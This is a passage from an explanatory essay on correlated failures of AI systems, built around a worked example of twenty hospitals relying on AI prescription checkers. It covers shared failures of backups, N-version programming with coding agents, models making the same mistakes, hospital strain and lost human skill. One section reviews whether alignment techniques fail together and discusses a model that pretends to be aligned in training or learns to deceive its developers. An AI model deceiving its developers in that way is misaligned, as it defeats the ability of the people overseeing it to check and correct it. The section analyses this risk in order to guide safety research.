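They also show that using different foundation models may not remove the floor, because agents might copy one another, and copy more under stress. In their example, agents normally pass on 10% of the average behaviour of the others, but 60% in a bad state that occurs 3% of the time. Even with no shared model, average harm in the worst 5% of cases is 0.292, compared with 0.173 overall. They assume the extra copying under stress and propose experiments to test it.

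### Learning between failures

The comparison so far assumes the same number of failures in both cases. In practice, besides creating a shorter queue, staggered failures may be fewer, because people can learn from the early ones.

Suppose that each failure has a probability f of leading someone to find the fault and fix it at every hospital before the next one fails. The first hospital always fails. The second fails only if the first failure did not lead to a fix, which has probability 1 − f. The third fails only if neither of the first two did, which has probability (1 − f)². Adding these up for N hospitals gives the expected number of failures:

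1 + (1 − f) + (1 − f)² + ... + (1 − f)^(N−1) = (1 − (1 − f)^N)/f

If f is 30% and N is 20, the expected number of hospitals that fail is about 3.3, so nearly seventeen of the twenty never fail. In a region with 200 hospitals, the expected number would still be about 3.3, because somebody would almost certainly find the fault long before all 200 had failed.

When all twenty fail on the same morning, nobody has time to learn from one failure before the next. The total is then 60 site-days, compared with about 3.3 when the failures are spread out, a factor of eighteen. In this example, the lost chance to learn accounts for a factor of six, and waiting for repair teams accounts for a factor of three.

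That average depends heavily on f, though. If a failure looks like an ordinary human mistake and leads to a fix only 5% of the time, about 13 of the 20 hospitals fail. Even with the original f, if the fix takes three extra weeks to reach the other hospitals, roughly three more will fail, bringing the average to about 6.3. Keeping f constant is also a simplification, because a hospital may dismiss one strange poisoning as a coincidence, but a third one somewhere else makes the pattern hard to ignore.

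### When failing together does no extra harm

The simplest exception is a region with enough repair capacity. With twenty repair teams, all twenty hospitals are back after one day and the total is 20 site-days, the same as in the staggered case. But few regions would pay for nineteen teams that are idle in an ordinary week. Capacity is cheaper if staff can fix the failure themselves with a restart.

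Another exception is an outage at a shared provider, which one repair can end for everyone. If that repair takes a day, the total is again 20 site-days. More generally, much of the cost of a repair may be fixed. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) includes a set-up cost for each intervention when it compares repair policies, so when several parts fail together, repairing them in one visit can be cheaper than making a separate visit for each.

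But a repair that works everywhere also makes it more useful to learn from the first failure. If the fault is a flaw in the model, correcting it after the first staggered failure would spare the other nineteen hospitals, so the total outage would be one site-day instead of the 20 if all failed together. Failing together is therefore worse unless fixing one failure does nothing to prevent the next, as with unrelated outages at the same provider.

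Waiting for a repair team also adds no harm if the harm is already complete. If each of twenty wrong doses kills a patient within the hour, twenty patients die whether the errors happen in one morning or over a year. A longer wait may still harm other patients if the assistants keep giving wrong doses until a team arrives.

Harm can also level off across a region. Once everything has stopped, further failures at the same time do less total harm than they would if spread out. Taleb and Douady discuss responses that curve one way over part of their range and the other way over the rest. Suppose eight simultaneous failures are enough to halt all planned surgery in the region for a week, and further failures add nothing. Sixteen failures at once then halt surgery for one week, while two separate groups of eight halt it for two.

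People may also notice a joint failure sooner. If outages at twenty hospitals each go unreported for some days, every day of delay adds 20 site-days in total, whether or not the failures are staggered. Waiting for teams adds 40 site-days when the failures are simultaneous. Leaving learning aside, a joint failure therefore does less harm overall if people notice it more than two days sooner than they would notice isolated ones. This is plausible for a fault that produces strange results, since twenty reports of them in one morning are hard to put down to chance.

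Finally, whether failures do more harm together depends on how many it takes to cause the harm. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) analyses AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps, where one failed step ruins the task. A tendency for failures to occur together doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it means fewer tasks are ruined, because more of the failures fall on the same tasks. The same tendency makes a redundant system more likely to fail, since such a system fails only if all its parts do.

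For example, suppose each of the twenty assistants has a 5% chance of failing in a given month. A drug trial that must restart if any of them fails has a 36% chance of getting through the month if the failures are independent, and a 95% chance if the assistants always fail together. But failing together is worse for a region that can cope with up to eight failures, because it raises the chance of having more than eight from about one in five million to one in twenty.

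Torrado (2026), in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, gives a general method for measuring how dependence between parts affects the reliability of a system that needs at least k of its n parts to work. The method separates the ways the parts' lifetimes depend on one another from the weight that the system's design gives to each kind of dependence. A moderate dependence in one design may therefore matter much more than a strong dependence in another.

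Torrado also shows that reliability can change even if the relationship between each pair of parts doesn't. If three systems each fail half the time and every pair fails independently, all three could still fail together a quarter of the time, or never. If all three were fully independent, they would fail together one time in eight. Studies of AI models' shared errors mostly compare two models at a time, so a hospital can't work out from those correlations alone how often its main assistant and two backups would all fail at once. Engineers therefore also estimate the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that makes all its backups fail too.

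## Why do backup systems fail along with the ones they back up?

Suppose a hospital has three systems that can each check its prescriptions, and each fails once in every 100 times the hospital needs it. If they fail independently, all three fail on the same prescription once in a million times (100 × 100 × 100). A fourth system would make that 100 times rarer.

Now suppose the beta factor is 0.1, so one in ten of each system's failures comes from a common cause that disables all of them. That cause strikes about once in 1,000 prescriptions, and when it does, it doesn't matter how many systems the hospital has. If p is the probability that one system fails and β is the beta factor, the common cause strikes with probability βp, and each system fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p. The probability that all n systems fail is therefore about

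βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

| Number of systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, if the beta factor is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The first backup provides nearly all the benefit. A fourth system reduces the chance of total failure by less than 0.1 per cent, and adding more can never bring it below βp. Redundancy can therefore improve on a single system by a factor of at most 1/β, which is ten in this example. Halving the beta factor to 0.05 would help far more than a fourth system, because it would roughly halve the number of total failures. Three systems would fail together as rarely as twice in a million only if the common cause accounted for no more than about one failure in 10,000.

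### Where the beta factor comes from and what it leaves out

The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced the beta factor in the 1970s, when reactor designers relied on sets of identical pumps, valves and generators and needed a simple way to account for shared failures. He later helped write *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1988), a guide for the American nuclear regulator. The beta factor also spread to other industries. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, suggests using it to divide a component's failure rate into independent and shared failures.

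The beta factor method is popular because it needs only one extra number. *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the software company PTC, explains that the method assumes a common cause makes every component in the group fail at once. Real causes often disable some components and leave others working. Suppose a company has records of 100 failure events in groups of three systems. One system failed in 90 events, two failed in seven, and all three failed in three. If one working system is enough, the group as a whole failed in only three events. If the systems vote and two of them must be right, it failed in ten. One beta factor cannot describe both cases, so some engineers instead use "alpha factors", which give the share of events that disable one system, two systems, and so on.

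The beta factor also doesn't account for what the systems share. A hospital's main assistant may use the same foundation model as one backup and the same cloud company as another, so a model fault and a cloud outage would each disable the main assistant along with a different backup.

The hardest problem with software is finding a value for β. Engineers can estimate it for pumps from decades of maintenance records, but a new program has no such history. According to Bao and colleagues, guidance from the American nuclear industry avoids the problem by having engineers assume that a software fault is certain to disable the entire redundant system, then calculate how much more likely reactor damage becomes. Bao and colleagues object that this can make digital systems look less safe than they are. The exercise is still useful for a hospital, which doesn't need to know β to work out what would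 happen to patients if every assistant failed.

### A backup that read the same damaged data

On the night of 10 January 2023, the American system that sends pilots safety notices, such as runway closures, became unreliable. It had three backup databases, one in Oklahoma City and two in Atlantic City. In *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration*, Nolen (2023) told the Senate that technicians switched to a backup and worked through the night. The system seemed to recover early the next morning, but problems with the data persisted. At about 7:15 he halted all departures in the United States, then lifted the order at 9:07. According to the National Archives (2023), more than 11,000 flights were disrupted.

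Contractors had accidentally deleted files while trying to correct the synchronisation between the main database and a backup. Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by* quotes an unnamed source as saying that the backup didn't work because it was trying to use the same damaged data. Nolen's statement doesn't confirm this directly, but it fits the repair he describes, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added a delay to the synchronisation so that bad data in one database cannot affect a backup.

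Keeping databases in two cities protects against a fire or a power cut at one of them. Synchronisation keeps the backups up to date, but it can also copy damage to them. The FAA eventually recovered the files from backup tapes, which presumably survived because nothing was updating them automatically. According to the National Archives, synchronisation now runs on a one-hour delay. This gives technicians an hour to notice damage before it reaches the backup, but the backup may lack the last hour's notices.

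A hospital could make the same mistake with AI. Its two assistants might run on different models but read patients' allergies from the same database. If someone corrupts the database, both will approve drugs that are dangerous for those patients.

Even a backup designed to be different can share something with the main system. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) gives the example of the space shuttle, which had four main computers and a fifth that ran different software. All five took their timing from a common clock. Minutes before one launch, a clock synchronisation problem made the four main computers appear to fail, and the launch team called it off.

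### Programs written separately

Copies of a program share all its faults, so engineers have tried N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification. The system runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. Engineers hope that teams working apart will make different mistakes.

In a study published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it with AI. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on one million random inputs.

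The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The same researchers and a colleague later examined the faults and found that a few kinds, especially mistakes in particular geometric calculations, accounted for most of the joint failures.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a theory in 1985 that explains why this happens. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. If two teams work independently, the probability that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

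(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So when some inputs are harder than others, the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams work in complete isolation.

Suppose 2% of prescriptions are hard, and each assistant fails on half of these and never on the rest. Each assistant then fails on one prescription in 100. Two assistants both fail on a quarter of the hard ones, which is one prescription in 200, instead of the one in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent. Three assistants all fail on one in 400, and four on one in 800. Each extra assistant still helps, but it only halves the number of prescriptions on which they all fail, instead of dividing it by 100.

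In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods. If one method has difficulty θ_A and the other θ_B, the probability of joint failure is

(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which means two assistants can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If one makes mistakes only on prescriptions for children and the other only on those for adults with kidney disease, they never fail together. The theory therefore supports choosing a backup that fails on different prescriptions, even if it makes more mistakes overall. For example, an old rule-based checker may be a better backup to a language model than another, more accurate language model.

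### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron and colleagues replaced the students with coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. They combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, each of which produced at most one program. The agents received the original specification, fifteen worked examples and one small function, but no suggestions for solving the problem. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests.

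On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of such inputs would have been 115.36. The difference is 29.20 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Programs written in different languages or by different agents still failed together. The 21 programs that failed at least once formed 158 pairs from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, when fewer than three would be expected if they failed independently.

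The most common mistake was geometric. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but this one looks like a misunderstanding of geometry. They did find a real ambiguity in how programs should compare angles.

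Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. A single program failed 387.44 times on average, and a group of three failed 130.99 times. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

The benefit was uneven, which the averages don't show. The worst program accounts for more than half of the single-program average of 387.44 failures. Without it, that average would be about 173. In a group, the other two programs usually outvoted it when it failed, and no group failed more than 419 times.

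The published totals are consistent with the remaining failures coming from eighteen programs that all failed on the same 419 inputs. Any group of three that included at least two of those programs would get those inputs wrong. There are 5,406 such groups, which would account for nearly all of the 5,452 that ever failed. Voting protected the system very well when only one program made a mistake, but gave no protection when two of the three made the same mistake.

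The shared mistake would also have been hard to find beforehand. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests. A developer could have chosen three programs that passed every test and still had a system that failed on every one of those inputs.

The experiment used one decades-old specification, unusually heavy on geometry, and one program from each set-up. Repeating it would probably produce different counts. The experiment also tested only mistakes in the programs, so its results don't apply to backups for a network outage.

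### More problems and a less favourable result

In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the same idea on 224 programming-contest problems. They asked twelve language models to write programs in five programming languages, with three styles of instruction and five attempts at each combination. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and ran the rest on about ten ordinary tests per problem, plus unusual cases such as the largest permitted input.

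To measure independence, they compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, the expected number of shared failures is 4 × 5/20 = 1. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and on unusual cases 72% did.

They then compared the gain from majority voting with the gain expected if failures were independent. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five, which was 43% of the expected gain with three programs and 44% with five. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only 27% of the expected gain with three and 24% with five. Giving the model different instructions made little difference, so a hospital that gives one model two different prompts should not count it as two systems.

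Some pairs of models did much better. Groups of three drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the possible gain. But the most reliable combination of two models scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, so adding a weaker model to a strong one and letting them vote can make the system less reliable.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of working out how its contents were arranged. Programs that appear to fail differently in testing can therefore share a fault that another input would reveal.

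The method's baseline assumes that every test is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty are enough to produce joint failures, so part of the measured correlation may have nothing to do with similarities between language models. This matters for judging whether AI models are more alike than human programmers, but it matters less to someone who needs a backup, because the backup fails on the hard input whatever the cause.

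The choice of problems also affects the size of the result. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that most earlier programs had solved and those that most had failed, and they did not test the most advanced models. They argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because the specifications are clear, whereas ambiguities in real software could mislead every model at once. They seem right about ambiguity, but real projects also allow more variety in design than short contest problems do.

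### Choosing models that fail differently

These experiments concern programs that models write. When a hospital asks several models a question directly, it also matters whether they give the same wrong answer. If two of three assistants recommend the same wrong dose, they outvote the third, but if all three recommend different doses, there is no majority and a pharmacist knows to look more closely.

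In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a large comparison of models' wrong answers, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Both results can be true, because two strong models may rarely fail on the same question but choose the same wrong answer when they do. A hospital would want to know both rates before choosing a second model as a backup.

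It is hard to predict these rates from what a company publishes about its model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a measure that anyone could calculate from a model's answers. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and collected about 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They then tested whether differences between two models' answers predicted how often both made the same mistakes on ten separate sets of benchmark questions.

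One of their measures was the difference in meaning. The other used file compression. A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. If C is compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

(C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42. Tieman and Markou also calculated this distance after scrambling each answer's bytes. They then subtracted the part of the original distance that they could predict from the scrambled versions, which left the part that depends on how each model arranges its text.

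Pairs of models with a larger remaining distance made the same mistakes less often. With the models' ability and differences in meaning controlled for, the rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative for all ten sets of questions. With only ability controlled for, the correlation for differences in meaning was −0.019, which was not distinguishable from zero. A hospital that picks a second model because its answers differ in meaning from the first model's may therefore gain no protection.

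The effect is small, though. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. Even the most different pairs of models made the same mistakes more often than chance. They scored 0.086 for shared mistakes, compared with 0.167 for the most similar pairs, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a group of them more reliable. Their measure could help a hospital shortlist models, but the hospital would still need to test them on its own hard prescriptions.

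### Do alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers use several alignment techniques (methods for making an AI system behave as intended), partly in the hope that if one fails, another will work. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, the source of the earlier ten-layer example. They compare seven techniques against seven "failure modes", conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

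Three of the techniques need comparatively few resources and fit easily into current training. People rate a model's answers in the first, an AI system rates them in the second, and a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the third. Dung and Mai judge that the three share five failure modes. For instance, a model that only pretends to be aligned during training could get good ratings under all three. All three could also fail if judging an answer is no easier than producing it, because the ratings would then be unreliable.

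Other techniques overlap less. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is pretending. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns inside the model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them directly. Dung and Mai judge that these two techniques share only one failure mode, which is that a model may behave well in training but dangerously in new situations. Six of the seven techniques have that failure mode. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on techniques that fail in different conditions, even if each is less reliable alone.

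The argument doesn't show how likely the techniques are to fail together, because techniques can share a failure mode without always failing together when it occurs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model learns to deceive its developers, and each of ten techniques then has an even chance of missing it. If the techniques work independently once the deception exists, all ten miss it with probability 0.1 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. That is far worse than if the techniques failed fully independently, but far better than the 5% chance if all ten missed the same deceptions. Dung and Mai's table cannot distinguish these cases because it records whether a technique is vulnerable, not how often it fails.

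Their choice of what to compare also makes overlap more likely. They chose general failure modes, which could affect many techniques, and set aside flaws specific to one. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and government controls, which they describe as promising additional layers because these differ so much from the techniques in the table.

Some individual judgements are doubtful too. The table lists no vulnerability to deception or collusion for iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into easier parts for AI systems to solve, but the text mentions both as possible problems. Dung and Mai call the whole analysis exploratory and uncertain. It gives developers good reason to test whether their techniques fail together, but no way to calculate the probability that they do.

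### What redundancy still buys

A backup still protects against any failure it doesn't share with the main system. A second model at a different provider can keep a hospital working through the first provider's outage, even if both models misread the same difficult prescriptions. Voting among several systems also protects against an unusually bad one when nobody knows in advance which one it is. If testing has shown which system is best, using it alone may be safer than letting it vote with weaker ones.

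If the beta factor is near 0.1, a hospital should usually buy one backup and spend any further money on making it different, for instance with a separate drug database or a rule-based checker. Wyman and Johnson warn that even separately written programs cannot correct an error in the specification they share. The hospital should therefore also check the instructions that both systems follow, since adding more models would not correct a wrong maximum dose in them.

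Adding a backup also changes which failures remain. In the example with a beta factor of 0.1, nine in ten of a single system's failures have causes that don't affect the other system. Once the hospital has a backup, both systems fail together for separate reasons about once in 12,300 prescriptions and from a common cause once in 1,000, so more than nine in ten of the remaining total failures come from the common cause. If that cause is a foundation model that twenty hospitals share, backups make total failures much rarer at each hospital, but most of those that remain can affect all twenty.

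## What happens when every site needs people and emergency services at once?

When a hospital's assistant and its backup both fail, pharmacists have to check prescriptions by hand. A hospital can usually manage this if it is the only one in trouble, because it can borrow staff and send patients elsewhere.

### Planning for a few failures at a time

Suppose each of the twenty hospitals needs an extra pharmacist on one day in fifty, because somebody is ill or a system is down. Sharing a few spare pharmacists through an agency is much cheaper than employing one at each hospital. If the hospitals need help independently of one another, more than three will need it on the same day only about once in four and a half years. An agency with three spare pharmacists therefore covers the hospitals almost as well as a spare pharmacist at each one would.

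Now suppose a common cause makes all twenty hospitals need help on the same days. Each still needs help one day in fifty, or about seven days a year, so each hospital's own records look the same as before. But on each of those days the agency can help three hospitals and has nobody for the other seventeen.

Emergency services share capacity in the same way. In San Diego County, for example, a crowded emergency department can declare "diversion", which temporarily sends ambulances to other hospitals. Mutual aid, in which hospitals agree to lend staff or take one another's patients, also depends on neighbouring hospitals being in better shape. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper on cyberattacks and cancer treatment, describes attacks on one radiotherapy supplier that affected more than 40 health systems. At one of them, Yale New Haven Health, more than 200 people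 with cancer went without treatment for over a week. It had to send patients to nearby hospitals, and could do so only because those hospitals could still give radiotherapy.

### How staff, outside help and time run out together

Suppose a hospital receives 60 prescriptions an hour. Three pharmacists are enough when the assistant is working, because they look mainly at the prescriptions it flags. If it fails, they have to check every prescription by hand. Each check takes four minutes, so the three can do 45 an hour. The backlog grows by 15 an hour, and after eight hours 120 prescriptions are waiting, which is nearly three hours' work for all three pharmacists.

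If this is the only hospital in trouble, a fourth pharmacist from the agency is enough to stop the backlog growing. If the agency has nobody free, a neighbouring hospital may lend someone or take a few of the most complicated patients.

If all twenty hospitals fail that morning, they run short of their own staff first. The senior pharmacist who would normally answer questions from the wards, or help at another hospital, is now checking charts. The agency then sends its three people to the first three hospitals that call. Neighbouring hospitals have nobody to lend and can't safely take more patients.

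The pharmacists also run out of time. To check 60 prescriptions an hour, the three of them must cut each check from four minutes to three, or let patients wait for their medicines. Hurried checks miss more errors, and each missed error can leave another patient needing urgent care. The vendor's engineers have twenty hospitals to restore, so the strain lasts longer at most of them.

### Hospitals next to a ransomware attack

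On 1 May 2021, ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays, struck a health system with four hospitals in San Diego County. Clinicians there went back to paper records, and ambulances took emergency patients to other hospitals. The disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared 19,857 visits across three four-week periods at two nearby emergency departments whose own computers worked normally.

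| At the two unaffected departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment room (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Median stay of patients later admitted (minutes) | 614 | 822 | 680 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

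Visits rose by only 15%, but more than twice as many patients gave up and left, probably partly because ambulance arrivals rose by 35% and patients who come by ambulance tend to need more work. The total time that the county's hospitals spent on diversion rose from a median of 27 hours a day to 47. Some emergency departments were therefore turning ambulances away when other hospitals most needed them to take patients.

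The attacked hospitals accounted for about a quarter of the region's inpatient discharges, so most of its hospital capacity was still working. The study can't show how bad things would have been if half or all of that capacity had been disrupted.

The study also can't show that the attack caused the whole increase. It had no comparison region, and visits were still about 10% above their earlier level after the attacked hospitals had recovered. Patients may have been slow to return to their usual hospitals, or demand may have been rising anyway. Dameff and colleagues had no data from the county's other two large health systems, and they did not measure deaths.

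A shorter attack may do much less damage, even if it hits more hospitals. Dameff and colleagues point to WannaCry, which infected more than 80 British hospitals in 2017. A later analysis found no rise in deaths that week, but the attack lasted less than 24 hours and technical recovery was fairly quick, so most hospitals may have had to cope for only a few days.

### Crowded hospitals during COVID-19

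Better evidence on deaths comes from the pandemic, when many hospitals were short of staff and beds in the same weeks. Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals*, studied 144,116 patients admitted with COVID-19 between March and August 2020. They calculated a monthly surge index for each hospital, comparing the number of COVID-19 patients, weighted by severity, with the number of beds before the pandemic.

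A later Canadian study with Kadri as a co-author, McAlister, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*, gives the formula for such an index:

10 × (W + 2I + 5V)/B

V is the number of patients on mechanical ventilators, I is the number in intensive care or on simpler breathing support, W is the number of other COVID-19 patients, and B is the number of medical and intensive-care beds. A hospital with 200 such beds and 40, 10 and 4 patients in the three groups would have an index of 10 × (40 + 20 + 20)/200 = 4.

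Kadri and colleagues compared busier hospital-months with the less busy half, adjusting for patients' risk. The odds of dying were 1.11 times as high between the 50th and 75th percentiles of the index, 1.42 times as high between the 90th and 95th, and twice as high above the 99th. Doubling the odds would raise a 15% risk of death to about 26%. They estimated that strain might account for 5,868 deaths (95% interval 3,584 to 8,171), or 23.2% of all deaths in the study.

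Strain did more harm from June to August than from March to May, although doctors had better treatments by then. ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave* (2024) describes a follow-up study of 620 hospitals during the delta wave of 2021. The study attributed about one death in five to strain and found higher mortality in every type of hospital, including the most specialised.

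Percentiles don't represent equal amounts of work, and the busiest 1% of hospital-months may have been far busier than the rest, so the rising odds don't prove that each extra patient did more harm than the last. *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) did find a steep curve. Its model predicts about 12,000 excess deaths within two weeks if intensive care across the United States is 75% full, and about 80,000 if it goes above 100%. But the usual form of the regression it used fits an exponential curve, so the steepness partly reflects the choice of model. French, Hulse and colleagues also warn that full intensive-care units are a marker of wider problems and don't directly cause the deaths.

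The main weakness of Kadri and colleagues' study is that patients in a surge may differ from patients at other times. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* followed more than 7,000 patients and found that the adjusted risk of death rose in the winter surge and fell afterwards. But during the surge, patients also seemed sicker when they first sought care. So some of the deaths that researchers attribute to overload might have happened even in a quiet hospital.

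Overload may do more harm when neighbouring hospitals are also overloaded. *Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* gives indirect evidence on this from 415,584 admissions to 144 Austrian intensive-care units between 2013 and 2022. Over the whole period, patients in units running above 100% of capacity had a 6% higher risk of death than those in units at 76% to 100%, a difference that could be due to chance. In 2020 to 2022, the risk was 18% higher, which is unlikely to be chance. An overfull unit can probably send its next patient elsewhere in ordinary years, but during the pandemic it often couldn't. The pandemic also brought a new disease and sick staff, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neighbouring hospitals being full.

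McAlister and colleagues found that as COVID-19 caseloads rose in two Canadian provinces, the risk of death rose for COVID-19 patients but not significantly for patients admitted for five other common reasons, such as heart failure and stroke. They see this as resilience, but selection may explain part of the result. In the busiest months, hospitals admitted fewer patients who were old, lived in rural areas or had several illnesses, and the study did not follow people who never got a bed.

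### How much of this applies to AI failures

An AI failure would usually add work for each existing patient, as in the pharmacy example, rather than bring a wave of new patients. Either way, staff have more work than they can do, so it is reasonable to expect the same kinds of harm, including longer waits, hurried decisions and patients who give up.

These numbers do not apply directly to AI outages. COVID-19 surges lasted for weeks, made staff ill and filled beds that working software could not have freed, whereas an AI outage might end within hours. The ransomware attack is a closer comparison because it disabled computers but left buildings and staff unharmed. However, it also cut off medical records and imaging, which is much more disruptive than losing a prescription checker would be. A failure of a widely used foundation model could be worse in another way, because it might affect far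 more than a quarter of a region's hospitals.

### People who are out of practice

In the pharmacy example, the pharmacists could still do the work by hand as well as ever. People who supervise automatic systems may not be able to, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine do the job may perform like a beginner when it stops.

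That day is also likely to be harder than an ordinary one. Human Factors 101's summary *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that people may have to take over at short notice, without knowing what led up to the failure. Something has probably already gone wrong, so they may need more skill than they did before automation.

In a Polish study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues tested this with 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres that had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

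*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence of lost skill. The Polish researchers did not assign examinations at random, so a change in patients or season could explain part of the fall.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 followed doctors for longer and found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again, across 5,013 examinations. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

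| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial has the stronger design because it was planned in advance and compared each doctor with their own earlier performance. But it was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining ordinary experience over those two years, which could have hidden some loss.

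Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. But the Polish situation is more relevant to an outage, because people lose the assistant while they are still used to having it. If their skills took a month of unaided work to recover, that would be too late to help on the first morning.

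AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later performance of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better. With only six doctors, individual differences between them could easily explain the result.

The evidence that AI erodes medical skill is still weak, and even in the Polish study detection fell by only about a fifth, so the endoscopists could still do the job. But endoscopists who use AI still handle the camera and look at the screen all day. Pharmacists who have not checked a full chart by hand for three years might lose more skill, and none of these studies tested such a long break from practice.

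### Too few people, or people who have lost the skill

Prescriptions pile up whether a hospital has too few pharmacists or its pharmacists are out of practice, so the two problems can look the same. Suppose the hospital has found its fourth pharmacist, but after years with the assistant each of them takes six minutes per prescription instead of four. Together they can check only 40 an hour, and the hospital needs six pharmacists to keep up with 60. More staff would clear the backlog, but six out-of-practice pharmacists would miss the same proportion of dangerous combinations as four.

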